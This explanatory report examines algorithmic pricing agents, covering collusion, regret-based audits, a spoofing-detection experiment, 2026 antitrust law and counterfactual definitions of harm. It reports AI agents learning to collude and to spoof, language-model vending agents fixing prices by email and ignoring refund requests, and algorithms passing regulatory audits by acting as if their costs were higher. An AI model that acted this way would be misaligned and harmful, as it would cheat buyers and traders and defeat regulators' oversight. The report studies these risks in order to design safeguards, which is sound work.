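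Comparing a seller's record with a single alternative price isn't enough. Hartline and colleagues describe two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose buyers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers collude at 0.66. One of them can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5, and charges them 0.30.

This set-up implies that the seller earns 0.178 per buyer on average, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so it appears to have no regret. But the discount for poorer buyers hid the collusion. If the seller had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, its profit from those buyers, averaged over all buyers in the market, would have risen from 0.158 to 0.171.

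Calibrated regret deals with this by considering every rule $\sigma$ that replaces each price the seller used with another:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_t\big(\sigma(p_t)\big)-u_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t$ gives the profit from any price in that round with the rivals' prices fixed, and $T$ is the number of rounds. A hotel can still charge more on weekdays than at weekends, as long as each price is a good choice on the days the hotel uses it.

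A regulator could apply this test to a firm's records without reading its code. But the records show only what sold at the prices the firm charged, not what would have sold at others, so its pricing program must sometimes try other prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes an earlier requirement that the program try every price. The refined test calculates the highest regret consistent with the data.

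The regulator also may not know the seller's costs. The original test gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using the cost within a plausible range that produces the least regret. In the kettle market, a regulator who thought a kettle might cost the shop 50 dollars would find no regret at a price of 60. If the regulator instead put the cost at no more than 25 dollars, the regret would be at least 625 dollars a day, and the shop would fail the test. The 2025 paper confirms that algorithms can pass even the refined audit by acting as if their costs were higher than they are.

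### High prices without threats

A ban on threats would not protect buyers, because competent sellers can keep prices high without them, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their basic model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who always takes the cheaper offer, up to a maximum price of 1. With 100 possible prices, the competitive price is at most 0.02.

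One seller uses a learning algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. The other draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution, without looking at its rival's prices, so it cannot threaten or punish its rival.

Suppose the lottery makes every price from 0 to 1 equally likely. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$, so it does best at 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The lottery seller makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero. The learner has no reason to charge less because the lottery's prices don't depend on the learner's.

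A better lottery raises the price further. If prices can take any value, let the lottery price exceed $p$ with probability $c/p$ for every $p$ from $c$ up to 1. The learner then earns $c$ at every price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the lottery is enough to make the top price its best choice. The lottery seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below the top, so it earns

$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^{2}}\,dp=c\,\ln\frac1c$$

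This is largest when $c=1/e$. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure by computer for lists of up to 200 prices. They proved a much weaker result for all lists of at least 20 prices, where a uniform lottery guarantees only about 1 per cent of the monopoly revenue. But they also proved that a learner with low calibrated regret and a well-chosen lottery form an equilibrium, in which neither seller can gain much by switching to any other algorithm. Both sellers are therefore optimising without making threats.

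The table shows which sellers would be at fault under each definition.

| Definition | Mistaken demand estimates | Threats | Learner against a fixed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the competitive level | Both | Both | Both |
| Reward and punishment | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Avoidable regret | Both | Both | Only the lottery seller |
| Agreement | Neither | Both, if a court finds an agreement | Neither |

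The lottery seller has high regret because it could have undercut the learner's actual prices in every round. The learner would have cut its prices in response, but the regret test doesn't account for such reactions.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand to cover such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replied that collusion requires at least two complicit parties, and that the learner is only responding sensibly to the demand it faces. Hartline has the better argument about the word's meaning, since a definition that counted the learner as colluding would leave it no way to set prices without colluding. But the buyer still pays far more than the competitive price. Hartline likewise concludes that a regulator would have to act against careless sellers as well as manipulative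 ones, which may be difficult.

The regret test also protects buyers only if it covers every seller. In this model, prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. If only one does, the other has a strong incentive to use something like the lottery.

### Adding history to the state

Since 60 dollars can be an honest price or a collusive one, a constraint based only on current prices will either punish honest shops or miss colluding ones. A designer could add past prices to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. In the Q-learning market, with two firms and 15 prices, remembering a second round would raise the number of states from 225 to 50,625, and the agent would have 759,375 table entries to learn. A third round would raise the number of states to about 11.4 million.

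If both shops charged a low price yesterday, remembering two rounds instead of one can show whether one shop cut its price first and the other responded. But a threat that works perfectly is never carried out. If both shops charge 60 dollars for 100 days, even a complete price history can't show whether they are deterring each other or relying on the same bad estimate until one of them changes its price.

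Harrington argues that courts rely on evidence of communication because they cannot observe what managers are thinking. Pricing programs are easier to examine, and he has proposed that regulators inspect their code or test how they respond to chosen inputs. The forced price cut in the Q-learning experiments is one such test.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that either method would be reliable. It is hard to predict a neural network's behaviour from its code, and a test can cover only a small share of the situations a deployed program will meet. A firm could also hide the collusive behaviour from the tester, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. In the Q-learning results, many agents also reacted to an unexpected price rise in the same way as to a cut, so a drop in price after a cut doesn't prove a threat of punishment.

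### Spoofing

Some offences also depend on intent, which doesn't appear in any record of prices and orders. Spoofing in financial markets is an example. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices in the order book, a list that other traders can read. A spoofer who owns shares posts large offers to buy just below the current price. Other traders take this as a sign of demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells the shares and cancels the offers.

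Honest traders also cancel orders, for instance when the price moves away from them. The US Commodity Exchange Act distinguishes spoofing from honest cancellation by the trader's intent. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering while intending to cancel before the trade happens.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether a program could learn to spoof when its only goal was profit, and whether a designer could prevent it. He built a simulated stock market with 1,000 slower traders, who compared the price with their own valuations, and 10 fast traders, who predicted price movements from the order book. He then added a hand-written spoofing program and recorded everyone's orders and cancellations in sequences of 20.

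A typical spoof is to buy shares, post three offers to buy, sell the shares and cancel the offers, but the same eight actions in a different sequence can be innocent. Byrd therefore trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's sequences. Its only input was whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. In new data, the network missed 1 of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of roughly half a million innocent ones.

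Those two facts about each of 20 actions allow about 1.1 trillion different histories, far too many for a table. The network can score a history it has not seen before, so Byrd could keep the trading agent's own state small and store the 20 actions in a separate record.

He then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. In one version, the agent could buy, sell or wait, but could not post offers below the current price or cancel orders, so it could not spoof. In another, it had every action needed to spoof, and nobody encouraged or discouraged their use. Two further versions used the network's score, $\Theta$, which runs from 0 for innocent to 1 for spoofing. One multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by $1-\Theta$, so a profit of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.9 counted as 100. The other applied the same factor to the agent's estimate of each action's value before it chose,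 which made suspicious actions less likely.

| Agent | Average spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Average daily loss of a fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Adjusted rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The losses in the last column exclude the fast trader nearest the exchange. The unrestricted agent's profit and losses are for the largest order size Byrd tested. With smaller orders, the agent earned up to about 121,000 dollars a day.

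The unrestricted agent learned to spoof simply because it was profitable. This is good evidence that a firm could end up with a spoofing program by accident, at least in a market where fast traders react predictably to the order book.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Byrd concludes that the guided agents made a good profit without learning to spoof, and their scores were low. But they earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to that agent. The guided agents may have found legitimate uses for their extra actions, or they may have misled the fast traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. The detector had learned from one hand-written spoofer, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises.

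The formula for adjusting choices has another weakness when the agent expects an action to lose money. It multiplies the estimate by a number below 1, which makes the loss look smaller, so a high spoofing score makes the action more attractive.

Byrd's network uses a measurable pattern of behaviour in place of intent, but under the law spoofing still depends on intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the Act, has said that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that spoofing by a program may not currently be a violation if its owner never intended it.

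### The law in late 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on collusion, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. Harrington says that the law prohibits only the communication by which firms come to collude, not the collusion itself or the high prices that follow. Firms may lawfully keep prices high by watching and anticipating each other, so he argues that programs that learn to collude without human involvement don't violate Section 1.

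Most recent disputes concern competitors that use the same pricing service. The most important ruling of 2026 is *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey. Hotel guests alleged that casino-hotels in Atlantic City sent current, confidential prices and occupancy figures to a program called Rainmaker. The program allegedly used the pooled data to recommend room rates, which its customers accepted 90 per cent of the time. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves.

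The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29. The court explained that parallel prices alone are not enough, and that guests need further circumstantial evidence, such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a hotel's own interests. The ruling only lets the case proceed, and nobody has yet proved the allegations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeals court to let such claims past this stage. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

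The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees courts moving towards a test based on data. Claims tend to survive only if they allege that competitors gave the software company confidential information and that it pooled this information to recommend prices. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a senior Justice Department official similarly told companies in September to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' confidential information. He also noted that a criminal case requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

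The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, produced more detailed rules. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court let a group of states continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

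California and New York have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another firm into adopting the price the method recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, prohibits residential landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to make its recommendations.

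Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, but it still involves coordination between firms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that this leaves a gap when self-learning programs coordinate prices without human input.

American firms also lack general federal guidance on working with competitors. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines from 2000. In early 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, and the FTC named algorithmic pricing as a possible topic. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

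### Legality as the definition of safety

A designer could avoid the dispute over definitions by telling the agent to obey the law. The rules are public, so a firm can read them in advance and outsiders can check whether it complied. Lawmakers, unlike a shop owner, are accountable to buyers. The penalties are also serious. According to Morrison Foerster, people convicted in a recent American price-fixing case face up to 10 years in prison, and their company faces a fine of up to $100 million.

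Some legal rules would be easy to build into an agent. A program can check whether a competitor's data are confidential and more than 12 months old far more easily than it can calculate the competitive price. Clear rules also protect honest firms. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, told the American agencies that liability should require evidence of coordination, and that using the same software as a competitor shouldn't be enough. Otherwise a firm might break the law just by buying a popular product.

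But a law-abiding agent could still do everything that the Q-learning programs did. The programs used no confidential data and sent no messages, so rules about pooled data and agreements would not have stopped them. California's law wouldn't clearly help either, because it still requires an agreement or coercion. The vending-machine models agreed on a minimum price by email, which would have carried much more legal risk in a real market. One of them soon undercut the others, but a price-fixing agreement can be illegal even if the firms don't keep to it.

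Courts are also slow compared with pricing programs. The Atlantic City guests sued in 2023 and did not learn until July 2026 that their case could continue. At one price change an hour, the GPT-4 agents would have needed less than two weeks to reach high prices. Damages may eventually compensate some buyers, but an agent that waits for a ruling before it treats a practice as unsafe could overcharge people for years. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter, the agent might also have to treat the same practice differently in Nevada and New Jersey.

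Rules that depend on intent are even harder to apply to a program. An engineer can't easily instruct a Q-learning agent not to place orders it intends to cancel, because its table contains only estimates of reward. If the law excuses spoofing that nobody intended, an agent limited only by the law could keep misleading other traders, and its owner would have a reason not to examine its trading closely.

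The law also permits some harmful pricing because courts can't easily stop it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that it was undesirable for firms to set prices in anticipation of each other's reactions. But he thought it was almost impossible to find a workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will respond. The designer of a pricing agent has more control than a court and can remove rivals' past prices from the agent's state or change what the agent is rewarded for.

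## Which losses to other people count as harm

A designer who doesn't want to depend on the law could protect people directly. The simplest rule would treat a state as unsafe whenever some third party is worse off there than in a baseline chosen for comparison. This rule could cover both refused refunds and collusive prices without proof of an agreement or an intention, but it would also forbid ordinary competition.

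### A price cut that halves a rival's profit

Suppose that both firms in the simulated two-firm market charge 1.77, and one of them cuts its price to the competitive level of 1.47. Before the other firm reacts, the demand formula gives these results per shopper and per round:

| | Both at 1.77 | One cuts to 1.47 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the firm that cuts | 0.320 | 0.331 | +0.01 |
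| Profit of its rival | 0.320 | 0.166 | −0.15 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.452 | 0.617 | +0.16 |

If the old prices are the baseline, the rival is worse off and the rule forbids the cut. The argument against the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A firm that competes for customers makes its rivals worse off.
2. Firms may compete for customers.
3. So a loss to a third party can't be enough to make a state unsafe.

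In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) support the second premise. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, including everyone it affects. In one of their examples, two large corporations develop competing AI systems, and each improvement to one corporation's system takes market share from the other corporation. They still count these systems as socially aligned, because society's norms allow competition that benefits consumers and obeys the law.

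A defender of the rule could reply that the price cut does harm the rival, but the buyers' gain justifies it. That may be the right description, but it gives up the rule. To specify which states the agent must avoid, the designer now needs a way to tell justified losses from unjustified ones. The designer has three obvious options: ignore losses caused by price changes, count only losses that involve a wrong, or add up everyone's gains and losses.

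### Losses that work through prices

Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, separated effects that reach a firm directly from those that reach it through the market. Economists now call the first technological externalities and the second pecuniary externalities. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a think-tank column, gives examples of both. Pollution that falls on a winery's grapes is technological, because the winery gets less wine from the same inputs. A new Burger King that takes customers from a McDonald's has a pecuniary effect, because the McDonald's earns less but can still make as many burgers.

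The first repair would ignore pecuniary losses, which permits the price cut. This makes good economic sense because when a price rises slightly, buyers' losses and sellers' gains nearly cancel. In the kettle shop, where each kettle costs the shop 20 dollars and 250 − 5*p* people buy at a price of *p*, a rise from 20 to 21 dollars costs buyers 147.50 dollars a day and adds 145 dollars to the shop's daily profit.

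But the buyers' loss and the shop's gain cancel only when the price is close to cost. A rise from 30 to 31 dollars costs buyers 97.50 dollars and brings the shop only 45. The rise drives away five buyers who valued a kettle at about 10 dollars more than it cost to supply, and nobody receives that lost value.

This makes the fix useless against collusion, which hurts buyers only through the price. An agent that ignored pecuniary losses could raise its price from 1.47 to 1.77 and count no harm, even though the reason for ignoring such losses doesn't hold at those prices. An economist would probably object, fairly, that the distinction was never meant to excuse market power. A designer could add an exception for market power, but would then have to define it, which brings back the dispute over what collusion is.

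Price effects can also matter when no firm has market power. Greenwald and Stiglitz's *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* distinguishes price effects that cancel from those that don't. It finds that when people lack information or can't insure against some risks, there is almost always a tax that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) state a similar conclusion in their title, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out only if a certain event happens, such as an insurance policy. Few workers can buy one that pays out if the wage for their trade falls.

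Even the distinction is hard to define. Lagueux recalls in *Learning from the debate on externalities* that Scitovsky opened his paper by calling external economies one of the most elusive concepts in economics. Lagueux thinks Scitovsky could have written the same sentence forty years later.

### Losses that involve a wrong

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. But Mill didn't think every harm justified a restriction. He argued that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, and that the losers have no right to be protected from that loss. He thought society should step in only if the winner used means that the general interest can't allow, such as fraud, treachery or force.

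On this view, the firm that cuts its price does nothing wrong, but a shop agent that invents a competing quote commits fraud. This repair handles both cases better than the first one did because it doesn't depend on whether the loss came through a price.

Collusion is harder to classify. Most people would say that two owners who secretly agree on a price harm the general interest. But the Q-learning programs exchanged no messages and used no deception, and the learner whose rival drew its prices from a fixed lottery only chose the most profitable response to the demand it faced. If harm requires a wrong, a designer must know which ways of setting prices are wrong before applying the definition to these cases. Mill's appeal to the general interest suggests an answer, but it requires some way to measure that interest.

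### Adding up gains and losses

The third repair is to add up everyone's gains and losses in money. The price cut then passes, with a total gain of about 0.02, and collusion fails because buyers lose more than the firms gain.

But most of what buyers lose to collusion goes to the firms, and transfers like this don't change the sum. If a vending machine keeps the 2 dollars a customer is owed for a faulty drink, the money only moves from one party to another. The same is true when a supplier loses 100 dollars to an invented quote, and in most thefts.

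The sum can rise even when an agent leaves its customers with no surplus. At 30 dollars, the kettle shop's daily profit and its customers' surplus are 1,000 dollars each. If the agent could learn the most that each customer would pay and charge exactly that, it would sell 150 kettles and make a profit of 2,250 dollars. The total would rise by 250 dollars, while the customers' surplus would fall to zero.

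Korinek and Balwit describe other ways to combine people's interests. A utilitarian welfare function adds up everyone's wellbeing, which equals total consumption only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. A Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Either could give more weight to customers than a sum of dollars does, but somebody has to choose the weights and estimate how much each person gains or loses.

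### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase objected to how all such rules frame the problem. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he discussed a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so Coase thought the task was to avoid the more serious harm. Banning the price cut would likewise save the rival 0.15, but buyers would lose 0.16 and the other firm 0.01.

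Coase also argued that if people could bargain at no cost, they would reach the more valuable outcome whoever held the legal right. In an example from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a paper mill pollutes a river that a hotel uses. The mill has the right to pollute, but clean water is worth up to $3 million a year to the hotel. If the hotel offers $2 million, and the mill would earn less than that by making paper, the mill accepts and stops polluting.

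By the same reasoning, buyers could pay two colluding firms to charge the competitive price. Buyers would gain 0.263 per shopper and the firms would lose 0.195, so a payment of 0.23 would leave both sides better off. In practice, thousands of shoppers would have to organise, and each would do better by letting the others pay, so bargaining can fail for them even if it solves the hotel's problem.

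Coase's argument shows that a designer must also count the cost of preventing a harm, but not that the two parties have equal claims. The hotel has to pay 2 million dollars only because the mill started with the right to pollute. If the hotel had started with the right to clean water, it would have kept the money. Any measure of harm must likewise start from an assignment of rights.

### Counterfactual harm

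Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the starting point explicit. They compare how a person actually fared with how the same person would have fared if the agent had taken a default action. Leaving out background conditions, the harm caused by action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\left(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y\right)\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and $U$ is the affected person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The formula weights each outcome $y^*$ that the person might have had instead by its probability given what happened, and counts it only if it would have been better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. On average, benefit minus harm equals the change in the person's expected utility.

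They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. The first saves the lives of 30 per cent of all patients and harms nobody. The second saves 40 per cent but kills 10 per cent who would have lived without it.

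A shop can face a similar choice between two pricing plans. One takes a dollar off the price for each of 100 customers. The other takes 5 dollars off for 60 of them and adds 5 dollars for the remaining 40, and everyone still buys. Customers save 100 dollars in total under both plans, but the second harms 40 people by 200 dollars in all. An agent could account for this harm by maximising $U-\lambda h$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes it more reluctant to cause harm.

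Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars, and her return will average 100 dollars with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the 80 dollars, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of 100 dollars into one of 2,000. An assistant that penalises variance shrinks or cancels the investment instead of adding the certain 10 dollars, because its objective treats losses it caused the same as losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, and if it is averse enough, it makes the safe trade.

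Some objectives score only what happened, as a bank balance does. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every such objective will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The proof shows that such a change exists, but not how often one would occur in practice.

### What the data can't show

Counterfactual harm is hard to measure, because nobody sees what the same customer would have experienced under the default. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this share is

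$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of outcomes under the chosen action, $r'$ and $\sigma'$ are the same for the reference action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last quantity, $\rho$, is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same person. It can't be estimated from the data, because each person experiences only one of them.

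Suppose a new discount scheme leaves customers a dollar better off on average, and the standard deviation of their outcomes is 2 dollars under both the old and new schemes. If each customer's outcomes under the two schemes are uncorrelated, the new scheme harms 36 per cent of customers. With a correlation of 0.5 it harms 31 per cent, and with a perfect correlation it harms nobody. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion changes.

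Harm is easier to assess when a shop raises one price for everybody. No buyer gains, so the harm equals the average loss. This method doesn't work for an agent that charges different customers different prices.

### Choosing the baseline

The formula also leaves the default action open. Richens and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would be happier with the clubs, but few people would say Alice harmed him, so the natural default is to give him nothing. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and keeping them harms him, even though the action and its physical result are the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition, and regard that freedom as a strength.

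In a market, the choice of baseline can determine whether a loss counts as harm. The table applies four baselines to the two firms. The middle column gives the buyers' loss when both firms charge 1.77, and the last column gives the rival's loss when one firm cuts its price to 1.47.

| Baseline | Buyers' loss from high prices | Rival's loss from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's shop is closed | None (they gain 0.14) | 0.38 |
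| Both firms keep charging 1.77 | None | 0.15 |
| Both firms charge 1.47 | 0.26 | 0.06, or none if it matches the cut |
| What each party has a legal right to | None without an unlawful agreement | None |

Comparing the agent's effect on others with what would happen if its shop were closed is the most literal way to define taking no action, and it gives the worst results. Buyers are better off with two expensive shops than with one, so a colluding shop counts as helping them. The rival would always be better off alone, so staying open counts as harming it. Yesterday's prices are easy to observe, but using them as the baseline treats whatever situation the agent inherits as acceptable. After a year of high prices, cutting them counts as harming the rival, while keeping them high counts as harmless.

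The competitive baseline gives the most sensible results here. It counts the buyers' loss in full, but not the loss of a rival that could recover by lowering its own price. However, an agent must estimate costs and demand to find the competitive price, and that price may be too low to keep a firm with high fixed costs in business. The baseline also doesn't fit the formula's definition of a default action, because the formula changes only what one agent does. If one firm had charged 1.47 while the other stayed at 1.77, buyers would have gained 0.16. They would have gained the full 0.26 only if both firms had charged 1.47, so the harm can't be attributed to either agent alone.

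Legal rights are easier to look up and work well for broken promises. They help little with prices, because a buyer usually has no right to a lower price unless the sellers agreed with each other to charge a high one.

### Agents that take account of others

Several research groups have built agents that give some weight to other people or to their surroundings. The earlier work mostly penalised side effects. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Be Considerate* that these methods compare the current state with a baseline, such as the initial state or the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. Some of them measure damage by how much the agent has reduced its own ability to reach other states or complete other tasks. That can stop a robot from breaking a vase it might need later. But an agent in a shop would receive little penalty if a customer overpaid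 and never returned, because the agent would have lost few options of its own.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent for what others can achieve after it has finished. At the last step, the reward becomes

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $V(s')$ is the total reward someone else can expect from the final state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much each side counts.

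They tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents each need the only key to a factory. In a version where both act at once, the first agent also receives $\alpha_2$ times the other's reward as they go along. A selfish first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the second fails its task and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other go first, which lowers its own score by 8 points and raises the other's by 8.

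A little consideration for the second agent helps a lot here because its loss is much larger than the sacrifice needed to avoid it. The results are less clear when other people's interests conflict. In a second example, one agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit. When the acting agent weighted the owner's interests ten times as heavily as its own, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

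Such conflicts are common in markets. Suppose a pricing agent gives some weight to its rival's profit and none to buyers' interests. Cutting its price from 1.77 to 1.47 would raise its own profit by 0.01 and lower the rival's by 0.15, so it will not cut if it gives the rival's profit more than about 7 per cent of the weight it gives its own. If both firms gave each other's profit full weight, they would choose the joint monopoly price of 1.93. Consideration for a rival can therefore amount to collusion. If the firms also gave buyers full weight, the best price would be 1, which covers the cost of each product but leaves nothing for rent or wages.

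One version of the method penalises the agent only for making others worse off than they were at the start, and does not reward it for making them better off. This version gives the agent no duty to improve anyone's life, but it also treats prices that were already high at the start as normal.

All of these versions need information about what other people value. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) removes this requirement by having the agent estimate what reward it would receive in the other's position. This works only if the two value similar things. For example, a shop agent rewarded only for cash would count a customer's payment for a kettle as a loss to the customer, because it would assign the kettle no value.

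Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, turned counterfactual harm into a constraint. Their agent may break a safety limit only if a default policy would have broken it at least as badly from the same position. They simulated a rover on a track with uncertain grip, where the default was to brake hard and steer towards the middle. Half the test runs began in positions from which the default would not have stayed safe. With the best version of the constraint, the agent caused harm in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for methods without a counterfactual comparison. When the task was parking a lorry and trailer, a different version did best, causing harm in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for methods without the comparison.

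It would also make sense not to blame an economic agent for unavoidable damage, since it may take over a shop that already owes more than it can pay. But pricing has no obvious equivalent of braking. A shop that stops selling hurts its customers, and one that freezes its prices may lock in a collusive price. Vaskov and colleagues designed their default policies by hand and tested only one agent at a time.

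Li and colleagues used a penalty instead of a constraint, and measured how much avoiding harm lowered the average outcome score. Their data covered 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one drug combination as the reference. A policy that ignored harm had an average score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8 per cent. With a moderate penalty, the score fell to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12.2 per cent. With a stronger penalty, they fell to 5.10 and 6.5 per cent. These figures assume that a patient's outcomes under different drugs are uncorrelated, but the pattern was similar under other assumptions.

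Each method reduced the harm its designers had defined, but none of the experiments tested whether that definition was right. There is usually more doubt about how to define harm in a market than in medicine or driving.

### A refund, a layoff and a snowstorm

If nobody can justify a single baseline for every case, a designer might list only those losses that people broadly agree an agent shouldn't cause. Korinek and Balwit recommend something close to this. They note the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. But people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never acts against the part of the ranking that people agree on.

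A refused refund is the easiest case. A customer has paid 2 dollars for a faulty drink, and the vending agent ignores the refund request, as some of the language models did hundreds of times. This customer is like Bob after he has paid for the golf clubs, so the right default is to pay the refund, and the harm is 2 dollars. Hardly anyone would dispute that if the drink really was faulty. If the default were to do nothing, the refusal would count as no harm.

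People disagree more about whether a layoff counts as harm. Suppose a packer in the kettle shop's warehouse earns 900 dollars a week. A machine would do the work for 200 dollars a week, and the packer's next best job pays 300. Replacing the packer gains the shop 700 dollars a week and costs the packer 600. The harm is 600 dollars a week if the baseline is keeping the job. If the baseline is what the packer is legally owed, there may be no harm when the shop gives proper notice, but skipping four weeks of notice that it owes does 2,400 dollars of harm.

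The machine produces a net gain of 100 dollars a week. But the packer probably couldn't insure against this loss, and may feel each lost dollar more than the owner enjoys each extra one. If the packer's dollars count one and a half times as much, the layoff does more harm than good, equivalent to a net loss of 200 dollars a week. Korinek and Balwit think that a system that creates a lot of value may be worth using even if it displaces some jobs. They suggest taxing excessive automation and giving the money to workers who lose their jobs, because a ban would go too far. On that view, the layoff isn't an unsafe state, but the packer still has a claim to some of the gain.

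Finally, suppose a snowstorm is coming and a town's only hardware store has 100 heaters at 40 dollars each. There are 200 households that want one, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from 40 to 240 dollars. If the store sells to whoever comes first, a random half of the households get heaters and gain 100 dollars each on average, or 10,000 in total. If an agent instead buys all the heaters and resells them at 140 dollars, the price at which exactly 100 households still want one, the households' total gain falls to 5,000 dollars and the agent earns 10,000.

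The total gain rose from 10,000 to 15,000 dollars because the heaters now go to the households willing to pay the most. Some of them may need heat more, and some may just be richer. Compared with the store's own price, the agent harms some households by 7,500 dollars in all and benefits others by 2,500. The agent told no lies, and no household had a right to a 40-dollar heater unless a law limits prices in an emergency.

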